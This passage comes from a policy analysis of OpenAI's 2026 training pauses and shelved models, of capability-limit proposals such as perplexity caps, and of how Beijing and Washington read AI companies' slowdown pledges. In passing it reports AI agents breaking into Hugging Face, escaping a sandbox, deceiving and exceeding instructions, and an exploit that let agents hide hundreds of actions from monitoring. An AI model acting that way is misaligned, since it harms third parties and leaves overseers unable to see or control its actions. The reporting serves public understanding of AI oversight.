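| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | By about the end of July | Resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | No restart date given in August |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | Released on 3 September |
| Training of its most capable models | Between 20 and 25 September | Resumed on 1 October |
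| GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported on 28 September | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November |

### What the restraint cost

In August, OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has given no figures for the cost.

The two training pauses add up to 20 to 25 days, about a third of the 72 days from OpenAI's admission on 21 July to the restart on 1 October. Counting delayed releases gives a higher figure. GPT-6 Astra came out up to 27 days late, and customers who would have had a new flagship model in October waited between two and six and a half weeks longer for GPT-6.2 Astra. If caution caused all of that delay, OpenAI lost up to about ten weeks of sales of its newest models. A reasonable rough estimate of the time lost over the whole episode is therefore three to ten weeks.

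Even the lower figure may overstate the loss, because OpenAI could use its computers for smaller training runs or to serve customers during the summer pause. The delay to the largest run could instead push the loss above the range, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

OpenAI now uses automated systems to monitor its models during training and testing, which it estimates takes about 20% as much computing power as running those models. This ongoing monitoring is what Quek calls an installment cost, but it is voluntary, and OpenAI could reduce it without anyone noticing.

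The Chinese government would see three to ten weeks as a meaningful part of the American lead, which Anthropic had put at several months or more. But that lead depends on whichever American company is ahead, and OpenAI's pause mainly gave Anthropic time.

### What outsiders could confirm

Outsiders know much more about the accident than about the pause. Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI admitted to it, and METR examined the agents' messages. The public has to rely on OpenAI for the dates when training stopped and started.

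OpenAI ended its September pause by resuming training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. A rival state that had slowed its own programme in response and relied on public statements would have kept waiting for 22 days after OpenAI restarted, at least twice as long as the pause.

Satellite images would not have shown the restart, but a foreign intelligence service that could read OpenAI's internal messages would have known about it within hours. The public part of the signal was therefore weakest for governments with the least capable intelligence services.

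A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the Trump administration in advance of its plan to delay Astra. This confirms that the company told its government what it told the public. The government apparently did not object, and as a military customer it had little reason to, because existing models kept working and the delay was short.

OpenAI gave outside researchers unusual access in some areas. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. According to Reuters, OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but they had not verified the fixes.

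OpenAI has also been slow to disclose some incidents. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes one that the company called similar to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. That may well be true, and if so, a foreign government can learn little from a period without reported incidents.

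### Restraint or repair

A sceptical analyst would see the pauses as repairs, since any company whose agents had broken into another firm would stop to fix the flaw, whether or not it wanted to win the race. OpenAI also had plenty of selfish reasons to pause. An agent that can get out of a sandbox might expose the company's secrets, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause.

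The timing supports this view. OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach but paused only after it. In September, it also stopped after an escape and restarted within days of fixing the problems it had found. If OpenAI had been slowing down because it feared where AI was heading, it would have had little reason to restart so quickly.

The strongest evidence of OpenAI's restraint is its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which was separate from the two pauses. The model had failed internal tests but had not attacked anyone. OpenAI could have released it with a warning or adjusted its standards, since it was already rewriting its safety framework that summer, most of which dated from 2023. Dropping a nearly finished product is closer to Kydd's idea of a gesture that a company bent on winning would not make. But a deceptive agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad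 product, and OpenAI was already warning more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A cautious seller might have shelved the model for fear of lawsuits alone.

The invented company from the earlier examples had a 0.20 chance of being sincere. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would pause after a breach like the one in July, a pause would raise that chance only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64) ≈ 0.22. If 60% of sincere companies and 30% of insincere ones would shelve a model for failing an alignment test, shelving the model would alone raise the chance from 0.20 to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24) ≈ 0.33. The pauses got more press attention, but the shelved model should change a foreign analyst's mind more.

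The repair reading still offers Beijing some reassurance. Self-interest is more dependable than altruism, and it will probably lead OpenAI to pause again after the next serious accident, whoever runs the company. The pauses also showed that OpenAI can halt its main training runs at short notice and that its investors and government will tolerate a halt of a week or two. But they give no reason to think that OpenAI would pause because a rival was ahead, or for months when nothing had gone wrong.

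OpenAI has adopted an internal rule that is more precise than its public promises. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff on named teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for a similar requirement on a larger scale, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

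### Limits that can loosen

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed rules for the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman consider AI development from commercial, national and human perspectives. They think commercial competition is healthy because it keeps power from becoming concentrated, and they accept that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

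Their first principle calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable, perhaps with AI's help. The second principle would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

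Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment. Read literally, this promise is unconditional and stronger than the stop-and-assist clause, which would have OpenAI help someone else finish. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a system threatened human control, and a company close to building superintelligence will have a strong incentive to decide that it does not.

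Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the proposal, dismisses the proposal as a "way of saying there are no limits". This criticism is fair to the first principle, because a limit that has no number and can always be loosened does not yet rule anything out. But it is too harsh on the second principle, which would restrict developers even if nobody ever agreed on a final ceiling.

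### Perplexity as a yardstick

For measuring progress towards the thresholds, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the words that actually came next in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is (1/64)^(−1/3) = 4. A model that gave equal probability to four possible words each time would have the same perplexity. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

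Pachocki (2026) argued for the measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wrote that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a very large amount of text, and that other methods mainly make use of what it learned there. He also published some of OpenAI's own scores, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for accepting "a real cost to itself". He also quoted a METR staff member who preferred perplexity to a limit on computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

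Perplexity would also be easier for foreign inspectors to check than alignment, which nobody can yet measure. Anyone with access to a model can calculate its perplexity on a text within hours. The inspectors would need text the model had never seen, since a model that has memorised a passage predicts it perfectly. They would also need to be sure that they had the company's best model. Companies normally want to look as capable as possible, but a company close to the limit would want to look less capable and could show the inspectors a weaker version.

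A larger problem is that companies can make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity of the base model, the version that pretraining produces. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models with public weights to estimate how much this matters. Among models with equal perplexity, capabilities improved 52% as fast as they did across the open-weight frontier as a whole, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading American companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so it would have to last about two years to delay AI by one. Developers under a cap would also put more effort into methods it didn't restrict, which could make progress faster than estimated.

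Those methods include reinforcement learning, which OpenAI paused in the summer. That training may have taught its agents some of the habits behind the Hugging Face breach. A perplexity cap would not have restricted it. OpenAI's second principle could, but only if the thresholds were based on more than perplexity.

### Rules between companies, federal law and the Security Council

Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They cite the September pause, which they say came "at a real competitive cost". If pausing alone hurts OpenAI, and it is asking others to agree on rules first, a foreign government should expect any further pause it takes alone to be brief.

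OpenAI addressed the proposal to AI companies, which could in principle include Chinese ones. Anthropic would rather have Congress set the limits. The law Amodei proposed in November would supply the inspectors and legal force missing from OpenAI's plan, but it would bind only developers within reach of American courts. China could read such a law and see when Congress changed it, which it cannot do with a company's internal rules. But China would still depend on US officials to enforce the law against companies whose lead those officials value.

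Altman had already told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, according to Constantin. China has a seat on the council, so he was addressing its diplomats directly, whereas most anti-racing pledges reach Beijing second-hand. He gave up little by making this appeal, and he had no power to deliver what he asked for. The United States and China can each veto a binding resolution, and that same month Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

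## How Beijing answered

Amodei published his essay on Saturday, 12 September 2026, and by Monday China's Foreign Ministry and the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, had both replied. Their replies are direct public evidence of how a rival government receives a call to slow down, but they carry different authority. The ministry's spokesperson speaks for the government. The Global Times has a combative style and can be ruder than the ministry. The researchers it interviews give their own views, although its editors choose whom to quote.

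### "Fear-mongering" and a "Cold War playbook"

Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, gave a short official answer at a regular press briefing on 14 September. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI, and that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive development". Xinhua, the state news agency, published his remarks under the headline *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

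Guo could have meant fear of AI, in which case he was dismissing the companies' warnings that their systems might escape control. More likely he meant fear of China and was objecting to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger, because he mentioned confrontation and competition in the same sentence, and Xi had himself been insisting that AI must stay under human control. Either way, Guo did not say whether China would consider a slower pace or whether he believed the companies would keep to one.

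The Global Times was more explicit. Its 13 September editorial, which ABC News quotes, conceded that the essay might look like a plea for global AI security, but called it "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and, in essence, a "Cold War playbook".

Amodei had indeed asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, including those for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The department may have acted for reasons unrelated to Amodei. But nine weeks after his essay, a Chinese reader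 could see that Washington had adopted part of what he wanted done to China and had not imposed the slowdown he wanted at home.

### A statement that came before the essay

Stan also reports that China's Commerce Ministry responded to the essay by accusing the United States of seeking "technological hegemony". If the report were right, the ministry would have treated a chief executive's personal essay as American policy, which would be strong evidence that Beijing sees no difference between the companies and the state.

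Stan is probably wrong that the ministry was replying to the essay. The ministry had used nearly the same words on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, in response to an advisory from three American security agencies. The advisory accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The full text of the ministry's statement is in 华尔街见闻's *商务部：美方AI蒸馏指控是推行科技霸权、搞算力垄断，中方坚决反对* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. ABC News also links the ministry's remarks to distillation. Stan relied on a Global Times report, which may have quoted the older statement as background.

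The ministry had already used this vocabulary in a statement of 27 July, when it described American threats to punish Chinese companies over distillation as typical "AI hegemonism". Beijing regularly complains of hegemony in American AI policy, so an outsider can infer very little from the word about how Chinese officials received Amodei's plan.

The September statement helps explain the hostile reception. The ministry accused the United States of tying the interests of individual companies and investors to national security. It also complained that certain American AI companies put sweeping regional restrictions in their user agreements. It named none of them, but Anthropic fits the description because it refuses to serve firms majority-owned by Chinese companies. Chinese officials therefore had a grievance against companies like Anthropic before its chief executive proposed slowing down.

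In the same statement, the ministry said that risks keep emerging at this stage of the AI industry's development, and that it wanted China and the United States, as major countries, to handle them responsibly. It said China was ready for constructive, professional discussions between the two governments, but would retaliate if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

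Around the beginning of September, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as China's conditions for those discussions. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, analyses a translation. The post attacked Anthropic by name and set two conditions. Negotiators would have to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and the United States would have to prove that any rules were equally effective against its own companies. CCTV asked whether Washington should not investigate companies like Anthropic and require third-party audits before asking China to restrict models and disclose risks.

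Anthropic went some way towards this in October, when it gave METR's staff employee-like access. However, CCTV also wanted American companies to publish the purposes and rules of their "identification mechanisms", and METR's reports on the speed of AI research do not cover those. An audit that Anthropic arranges itself also falls short of one that its government requires.

### Three researchers in the Global Times

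The newspaper followed its editorial with a report quoting three Chinese researchers, whose arguments Stan summarises. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, called Amodei's proposal inappropriate, groundless and hostile. He pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's access to chips, computing power and models, and openly seeks to widen the American lead.

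Xiao Qian, of the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with China's open-source models, which anyone can download and which are often cheaper to use than Anthropic's. A slowdown that also bound Chinese developers would help protect Anthropic's sales. The Fudan University researchers who studied Anthropic's conditional pledge in June had raised a similar suspicion about its plans to sell shares.

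Liu Shaoshan directs research on embodied AI, the kind that controls robots, at an institute in Shenzhen. He argued that once people speak of AI as deciding a country's security and the fate of civilisation, the firms that build it stop being ordinary businesses and become "strategic infrastructure".

Liu's conclusion follows from Amodei's own premises. If AI gives the military advantage Amodei claims, no government would willingly leave it to a private company. A Chinese official who believes Amodei about the power of AI therefore has reason to doubt that Amodei will be free to decide how fast to build it, and to give his personal promise less weight.

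### The rejection in Hong Kong

In early December, after Amodei and Altman published their November proposals, senior Chinese AI figures rejected the very idea of slowing down. They were speaking at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relays a South China Morning Post report of the discussion.

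"Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. He argued that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry and should focus on making AI trustworthy. Gong Ke, who heads the Chinese Institute for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful figures with vested interests. Officials may well listen to both, given their positions, but neither was announcing official policy.

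Both left room for some restrictions. Gao would accept limits on systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. Gong called for mandatory incident reporting and offered civil aviation as a model because strict safety rules there coexist with innovation. Aviation rules do cause delays, though, since regulators must certify a new aircraft before it can carry airline passengers. OpenAI has proposed a similar requirement, that developers show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

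Much of the discussion concerned recursive self-improvement, and the panellists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with it. Amodei's proposed law would put a speed limit on such self-improvement. An AI system that redesigns its successors could easily exceed its original design, so Gao's exception and Amodei's speed limit might cover some of the same systems.

Xue Lan, the dean of Xiao's institute at Tsinghua, moderated the session. He cautioned that developers might get no warning before a model exceeded its limits. This is a problem for Gao's position, because without warning, a rule that applies only to systems that can exceed their limits may take effect too late. Developers would have to slow down before they reached the limit, which is close to what Amodei had proposed.

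### What the objections have in common, and what would answer them

The critics disagreed with the American companies for different reasons, and a company could answer only some of them.

| Objection | Who raised it | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The companies have commercial or hidden motives | Xiao, Gong, the Global Times editorial | Sacrifices that do not also hurt Chinese competitors |
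| The offer comes with chip controls | Xiang, the Global Times editorial | An American offer to freeze or ease the controls |
| AI companies are instruments of state power | Liu | A commitment by the US government itself |
| AI should not slow down without good reason | Gao, Gong | Evidence of a specific danger |

Only the objection about motives concerns whether the companies mean what they promise. Even if every Chinese official believed Amodei wanted to slow down, Xiang would still object to the chip controls, and Gao would still see no reason for China to slow its own industry.

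Xiang objects because he believes Amodei is sincere in asking for a bigger American lead. Trager's theory predicts this pattern, and Anthropic had already backed its position on China by turning away Chinese-owned customers. Chinese critics therefore had good reason to give the hostile part of the essay more weight than the friendly part.

Negotiators could probably make the most progress on the objection to chip controls, because it concerns the terms of a deal and not anyone's character. But it is also the objection on which Amodei has been least willing to move. Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis, described Beijing's difficulty to ABC News: if the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to advanced computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Lee thinks each country wants to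 prevent the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. If so, easing the controls only during a slowdown might not satisfy China, since Washington could restore them afterwards.

Xi has also called for a global framework that gives developing countries a voice, and has urged the United Nations to take a leading role. Amodei's plan would instead have democracies agree first and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Even without the chip controls, Beijing would be joining an arrangement designed by its rivals, which may be partly why Guo spoke of "open and inclusive" development.

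Chinese comments on earlier pledges were milder. Yi Zeng welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and wanted companies to act on them, and the Fudan researchers criticised Anthropic's June pledge mainly for its vagueness. Neither the commitments nor the June pledge appeared in the same document as a request to cut off China's chips. The people and occasions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that what a company attaches to a pledge affects how Chinese readers receive it. Neither Guo's reported answer nor the Commerce Ministry's September statement refers to OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause.

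### What the two governments agreed in September

While Chinese commentators were attacking Amodei's plan, American and Chinese officials were planning an AI dialogue to follow up on Trump and Xi's May meeting in Beijing. Before the dialogue took place, Reuters reported that Washington had floated the idea of asking American and Chinese companies to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to the Center for American Progress. Each government would have had to rely on voluntary conduct by the other's companies. The think tank considered the idea insufficient after the summer's incidents, and the reported results do not include it.

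Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House afterwards announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue may not be limited to systems far beyond human ability.

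The White House said both sides had agreed to use this name, but *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless, but it shows how little of the agreement the two governments had worded jointly. They published separate accounts, and the Chinese one was one page long.

The two accounts agree on the main results: the dialogue, the November date and the incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the countries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", so that it would not rest only on the two leaders' personal relationship. CBS News' *Trump and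 Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that the leaders finished their talks without a formal AI agreement, and that US officials had announced the plan for an incident line before the talks began.

The Center for American Progress had hoped for more. Before the talks, it proposed five results:

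- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a declaration that both sides should publish research on alignment and control
- a joint statement by the two presidents

The governments agreed to the red phone and set a date for a general dialogue. The reported results contain no shared definition and no commitment to discuss pacing.

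An incident channel could still reduce one of the dangers that a promise to slow down is meant to address. In July, Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had attacked it. If the target had been a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have taken the break-in for an American attack. A quick warning from Washington could prevent that mistake if Beijing believed it.

The two governments could also use such a channel to announce when a company had stopped or restarted training. A foreign government would then not have had to wait three weeks to learn of OpenAI's October restart. But a restart is not an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

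### Whether the dialogue has met

Xinhua referred to the meeting planned for November as the "next round", which implies there had been an earlier one. The most likely candidate is the meeting between the two countries' trade negotiators the weekend before Xi's visit, which also covered AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the negotiators' exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. After the summit, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

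In a speech on 10 November, Bessent, who led the American side, said he wanted the two countries to use the next round to compare their methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not propose that either country slow down. A week later, neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

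Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for an hour, at a summit of Pacific Rim countries in Shenzhen. Xi told Trump that China and the United States should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to the Chinese account of the meeting, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). By the same account, Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue. That day Trump told leaders at the summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

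Bessent announced one concrete result the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, however capable the AI. The Chinese account includes Xi's general remark about human control but not this agreement. If both governments confirm it, the agreement will put a worthwhile limit on how they use AI in war, but it will not affect how fast anyone builds more capable models. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in the same interview that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

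The dialogue may not have met in November. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. On 3 December, Kanchwala described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Gong told the Hong Kong forum that the two sides should put the channel into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. His advice suggests that officials had not yet settled those questions.

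The delay may be temporary. Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, suggested in Ng's report *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that the two sides may prefer to build trust through quick results on easier subjects, such as farm trade, before turning to AI and chips.

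### Whether the companies' warnings made a difference

ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) lists recent statements by Amodei, Altman and OpenAI, and concludes that they "helped set the stage" for the summit. The order of events suggests that they played a smaller part than that.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing; officials plan an AI dialogue as a follow-up |
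| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 27 July | China's Commerce Ministry asks Washington for stronger dialogue on AI |
| 28 July | Employees of American companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Late August | Bessent previews an agenda that includes keeping powerful AI from non-state actors |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay |
| 19–20 September | Bessent works on the incident channel with Chinese officials |
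| 23 September | Altman and other company leaders address the UN Security Council |
| 24–25 September | Trump and Xi hold talks in Washington |

The plan for a dialogue was about four months old when Amodei published, and China had asked for more talks on AI the day before the employees' petition. Xi's remarks about human control were not a reply to the companies either, since he had used almost the same phrase earlier, at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up.

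The content of the agreement also suggests that the pledges did not cause it. The company leaders were asking for slower development, but the governments agreed to exchange views and report accidents. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If the calls for slower development had influenced either president, the agreement would probably have addressed the pace of development.

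There is a stronger case that the summer's accidents influenced Beijing. The Center for American Progress thinks the shock of the escaped agents helped persuade leaders on both sides that they had reason to talk, and an incident channel is the natural response to such an event. The companies contributed by admitting what had happened. Toner, the former OpenAI director, has argued that a "huge way to influence China" is to show honestly what Americans are observing and doing about it, and she called the Hugging Face attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of AI could look like. Crawford and Sobel's reasoning also supports such admissions over promises.

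The warnings could still have mattered. In early September, one report said the AI discussion would not take place, so something may have rescued it in the following two weeks, when Amodei's essay appeared and drew publicity. OpenAI also called on governments to set up secure channels for sharing threats, but it did so in the week of the summit, after Bessent had already discussed one with the Chinese. Without testimony from the negotiators, the dates show at most that company leaders made it easier for politicians to take up a subject already on their agenda. Altman, Musk and others also had personal access at the state dinner for Xi, but what they told either president there is not public.

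### What Beijing may think in private

Chinese officials had good reasons to answer Amodei coldly, whatever they believed. They want the chip controls lifted, and praising an essay that defends those controls would have weakened their position. Their audience at home had also just read about a plan for containing China.

Some invented numbers show how little a hostile reply reveals. Suppose an outsider sees a 0.20 chance that China's leaders privately believe the American companies would really slow down. Suppose also that leaders who believed it would reply with hostility 80% of the time, because of the chip controls, and that leaders who did not believe it would do so 90% of the time. After a hostile reply, the chance that they believe it is:

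(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.16 / 0.88 ≈ 0.18

A friendly reply would have raised the estimate to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.08) ≈ 0.33, so China's failure to send one lowers it, but only slightly.

There are hints that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously even if they dismiss the people warning of it. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, called in an article for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. The Center for American Progress reasons that an AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. It believes the Party probably worries more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors than about Chinese laboratories, which the Party thinks it can control. If so, Beijing has a strong interest in American restraint and would want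 the pledges kept. But this is an inference by Americans about what the Party ought to want, and even if it is correct, it does not show that Beijing relies on the pledges.

Shared vocabulary can also hide disagreement. Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, notes that people in China use "loss of control" in many senses. An official who promises to keep AI under human control might mean preventing it from acting on its own or keeping it under the Party's control.

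China's actions are stronger evidence than its speeches, and they do not suggest that it is counting on an American slowdown. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own chip industry. He has an interest in presenting the controls as harmless to Nvidia and effective against China. If he is right, however, China is preparing for a long competition. That could be sensible even if Beijing thought the companies were fairly likely to keep their pledges, since the preparations would take years and China would need them if the companies changed their minds.

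A Chinese offer to slow down in return, with terms for checking both sides, would be much stronger evidence that Beijing takes the pledges seriously. So would a request for the kind of access that Anthropic refused to give a British parliamentary committee. If Beijing considered the pledges worthless, it would have little reason to ask how well Anthropic was keeping them, although it might still request access to try to learn how the company builds its models.

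## Chinese companies' promises and how Washington reads them

American officials have to judge promises from Chinese AI companies, just as Beijing has to judge those from OpenAI and Anthropic. If both governments distrust the other side's companies for the same reasons, the problem probably lies in company promises in general rather than in either country's law or politics. The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese developers' joint safety commitments don't include an offer to slow down or stop.

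### What 17 companies signed

The main Chinese promises are in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (December 2024). The 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud business, along with two state-owned telecoms groups. StepFun and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, were not among them.

The companies promised to put a named leader and a specialist team in charge of safety, test models before releasing them, protect data, secure their infrastructure, disclose what their models can and cannot do, and research the risks of frontier systems. None of these six commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI, and the text describes no situation in which a company would stop. The preamble presents the commitments as a way to "seize this new round of development opportunities".

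*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the Chinese companies' commitments with the Seoul commitments of May 2024 and finds some identical wording. But the Chinese companies promised only to define "realistic" safety baselines, whereas the Seoul signatories promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. Singer suggests that such red lines may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI after a crackdown on technology companies.

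CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country in international discussions of AI safety, published an expanded version in July 2025 as the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*. The new version added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and more text on preventing misuse, but dropped a phrase from 2024 about studying "uncontrollable elements" in applications such as AI agents. Loss of control is the danger behind most American calls for a slowdown, so this cut took the text further from an anti-racing pledge. The cut probably does not reflect a settled policy of ignoring the danger, since Xi called in July 2026 for China to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026).

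The English text of the 2025 framework says self-regulation is critical to gaining "the trust of the international community", while the Chinese text refers only to the trust of society (社会信任). This may just be a translator's choice, but it affects how an American should read the framework, because a promise to one's own public can be more believable than one written for foreigners. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes a similar argument about Chinese scientists who warn Chinese audiences, in Chinese, about AI risks. Even if their warnings were propaganda, their main effect would be on opinion in China.

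Outsiders disagree about whether the companies have kept their word. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025) that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul promises. A reader commented that the first point was highly misleading, arguing that the second round was only a plan for future work and that DeepSeek and others had disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the original commitments. If the reader is right, DeepSeek's absence means little, but the public would still be relying on the companies' own accounts.

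American officials could learn more from independent tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that led the work on the commitments, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025. It placed nine in its medium-risk category, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT has published most of its results without naming the models, so American officials often cannot tell which company has a problem.

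### "Restraint" at DeepSeek

A leaked transcript gives a much more candid view of how one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, thinks about competition. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to potential investors for about four hours in May 2026, and accounts of the meeting spread online in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* ("Liang Wenfeng's investor meeting") (2026) warns that software transcribed the recording and AI then tidied the text without separating the speakers, so names and numbers may be wrong.

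Feng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that Liang kept returning to the idea of "restraint", by which he meant restraint in pursuing money and market share. DeepSeek publishes its models, does not chase users, and sets prices that recover the cost of its hardware in about ten months. Liang called restraint a strategy that improves DeepSeek's chances of achieving AGI, though an American who saw only the word might think the company was inclined to slow down.

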